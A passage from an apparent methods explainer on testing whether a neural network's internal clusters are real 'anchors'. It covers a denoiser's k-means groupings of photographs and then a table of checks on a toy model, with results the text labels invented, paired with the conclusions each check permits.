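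The researchers repeated k-means from different starting points, including the centres of the labelled classes. Individual photographs changed clusters, but the same kinds of grouping came back. This tests the clustering algorithm on one trained network, so it doesn't show whether another training run would give the same groups. The researchers also didn't compare the network with one kept from clustering, so there is no evidence about efficiency. They didn't claim that the clusters were anchors, and their results support the more limited conclusion that the denoiser learned to place similar-looking photographs near each other and uses those positions to produce images.

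### Results and permitted conclusions

| Check | Toy model's result (invented) | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Groups in all 64 dimensions | Silhouette 0.71; smooth paths reach 0.52 | The vectors form six separate groups |
| Labels, objective, activation function and inputs | None of them accounts for the groups | The set-up doesn't dictate the groups in an obvious way |
| Untrained copies | Highest of 99 scores 0.49; $p = 0.01$ | Training produced the grouping |
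| Exchange of anchors | Predicted answer 88% of the time; controls 1% and 4% | The later layers use the directions between the groups |
| Misplaced blocks | Predicted answer 6% of the time | The centres are anchors and not just averages |
| Equal parameters | Error 2.1%; 3.0% without clustering | Anchors are more efficient than an evenly spaced path |
| Other seeds, widths and data | Same groups in 18 of 20 seeds; four groups in narrow networks; nine for 90 positions | Wide enough networks of this kind learn anchors for blocks of ten |
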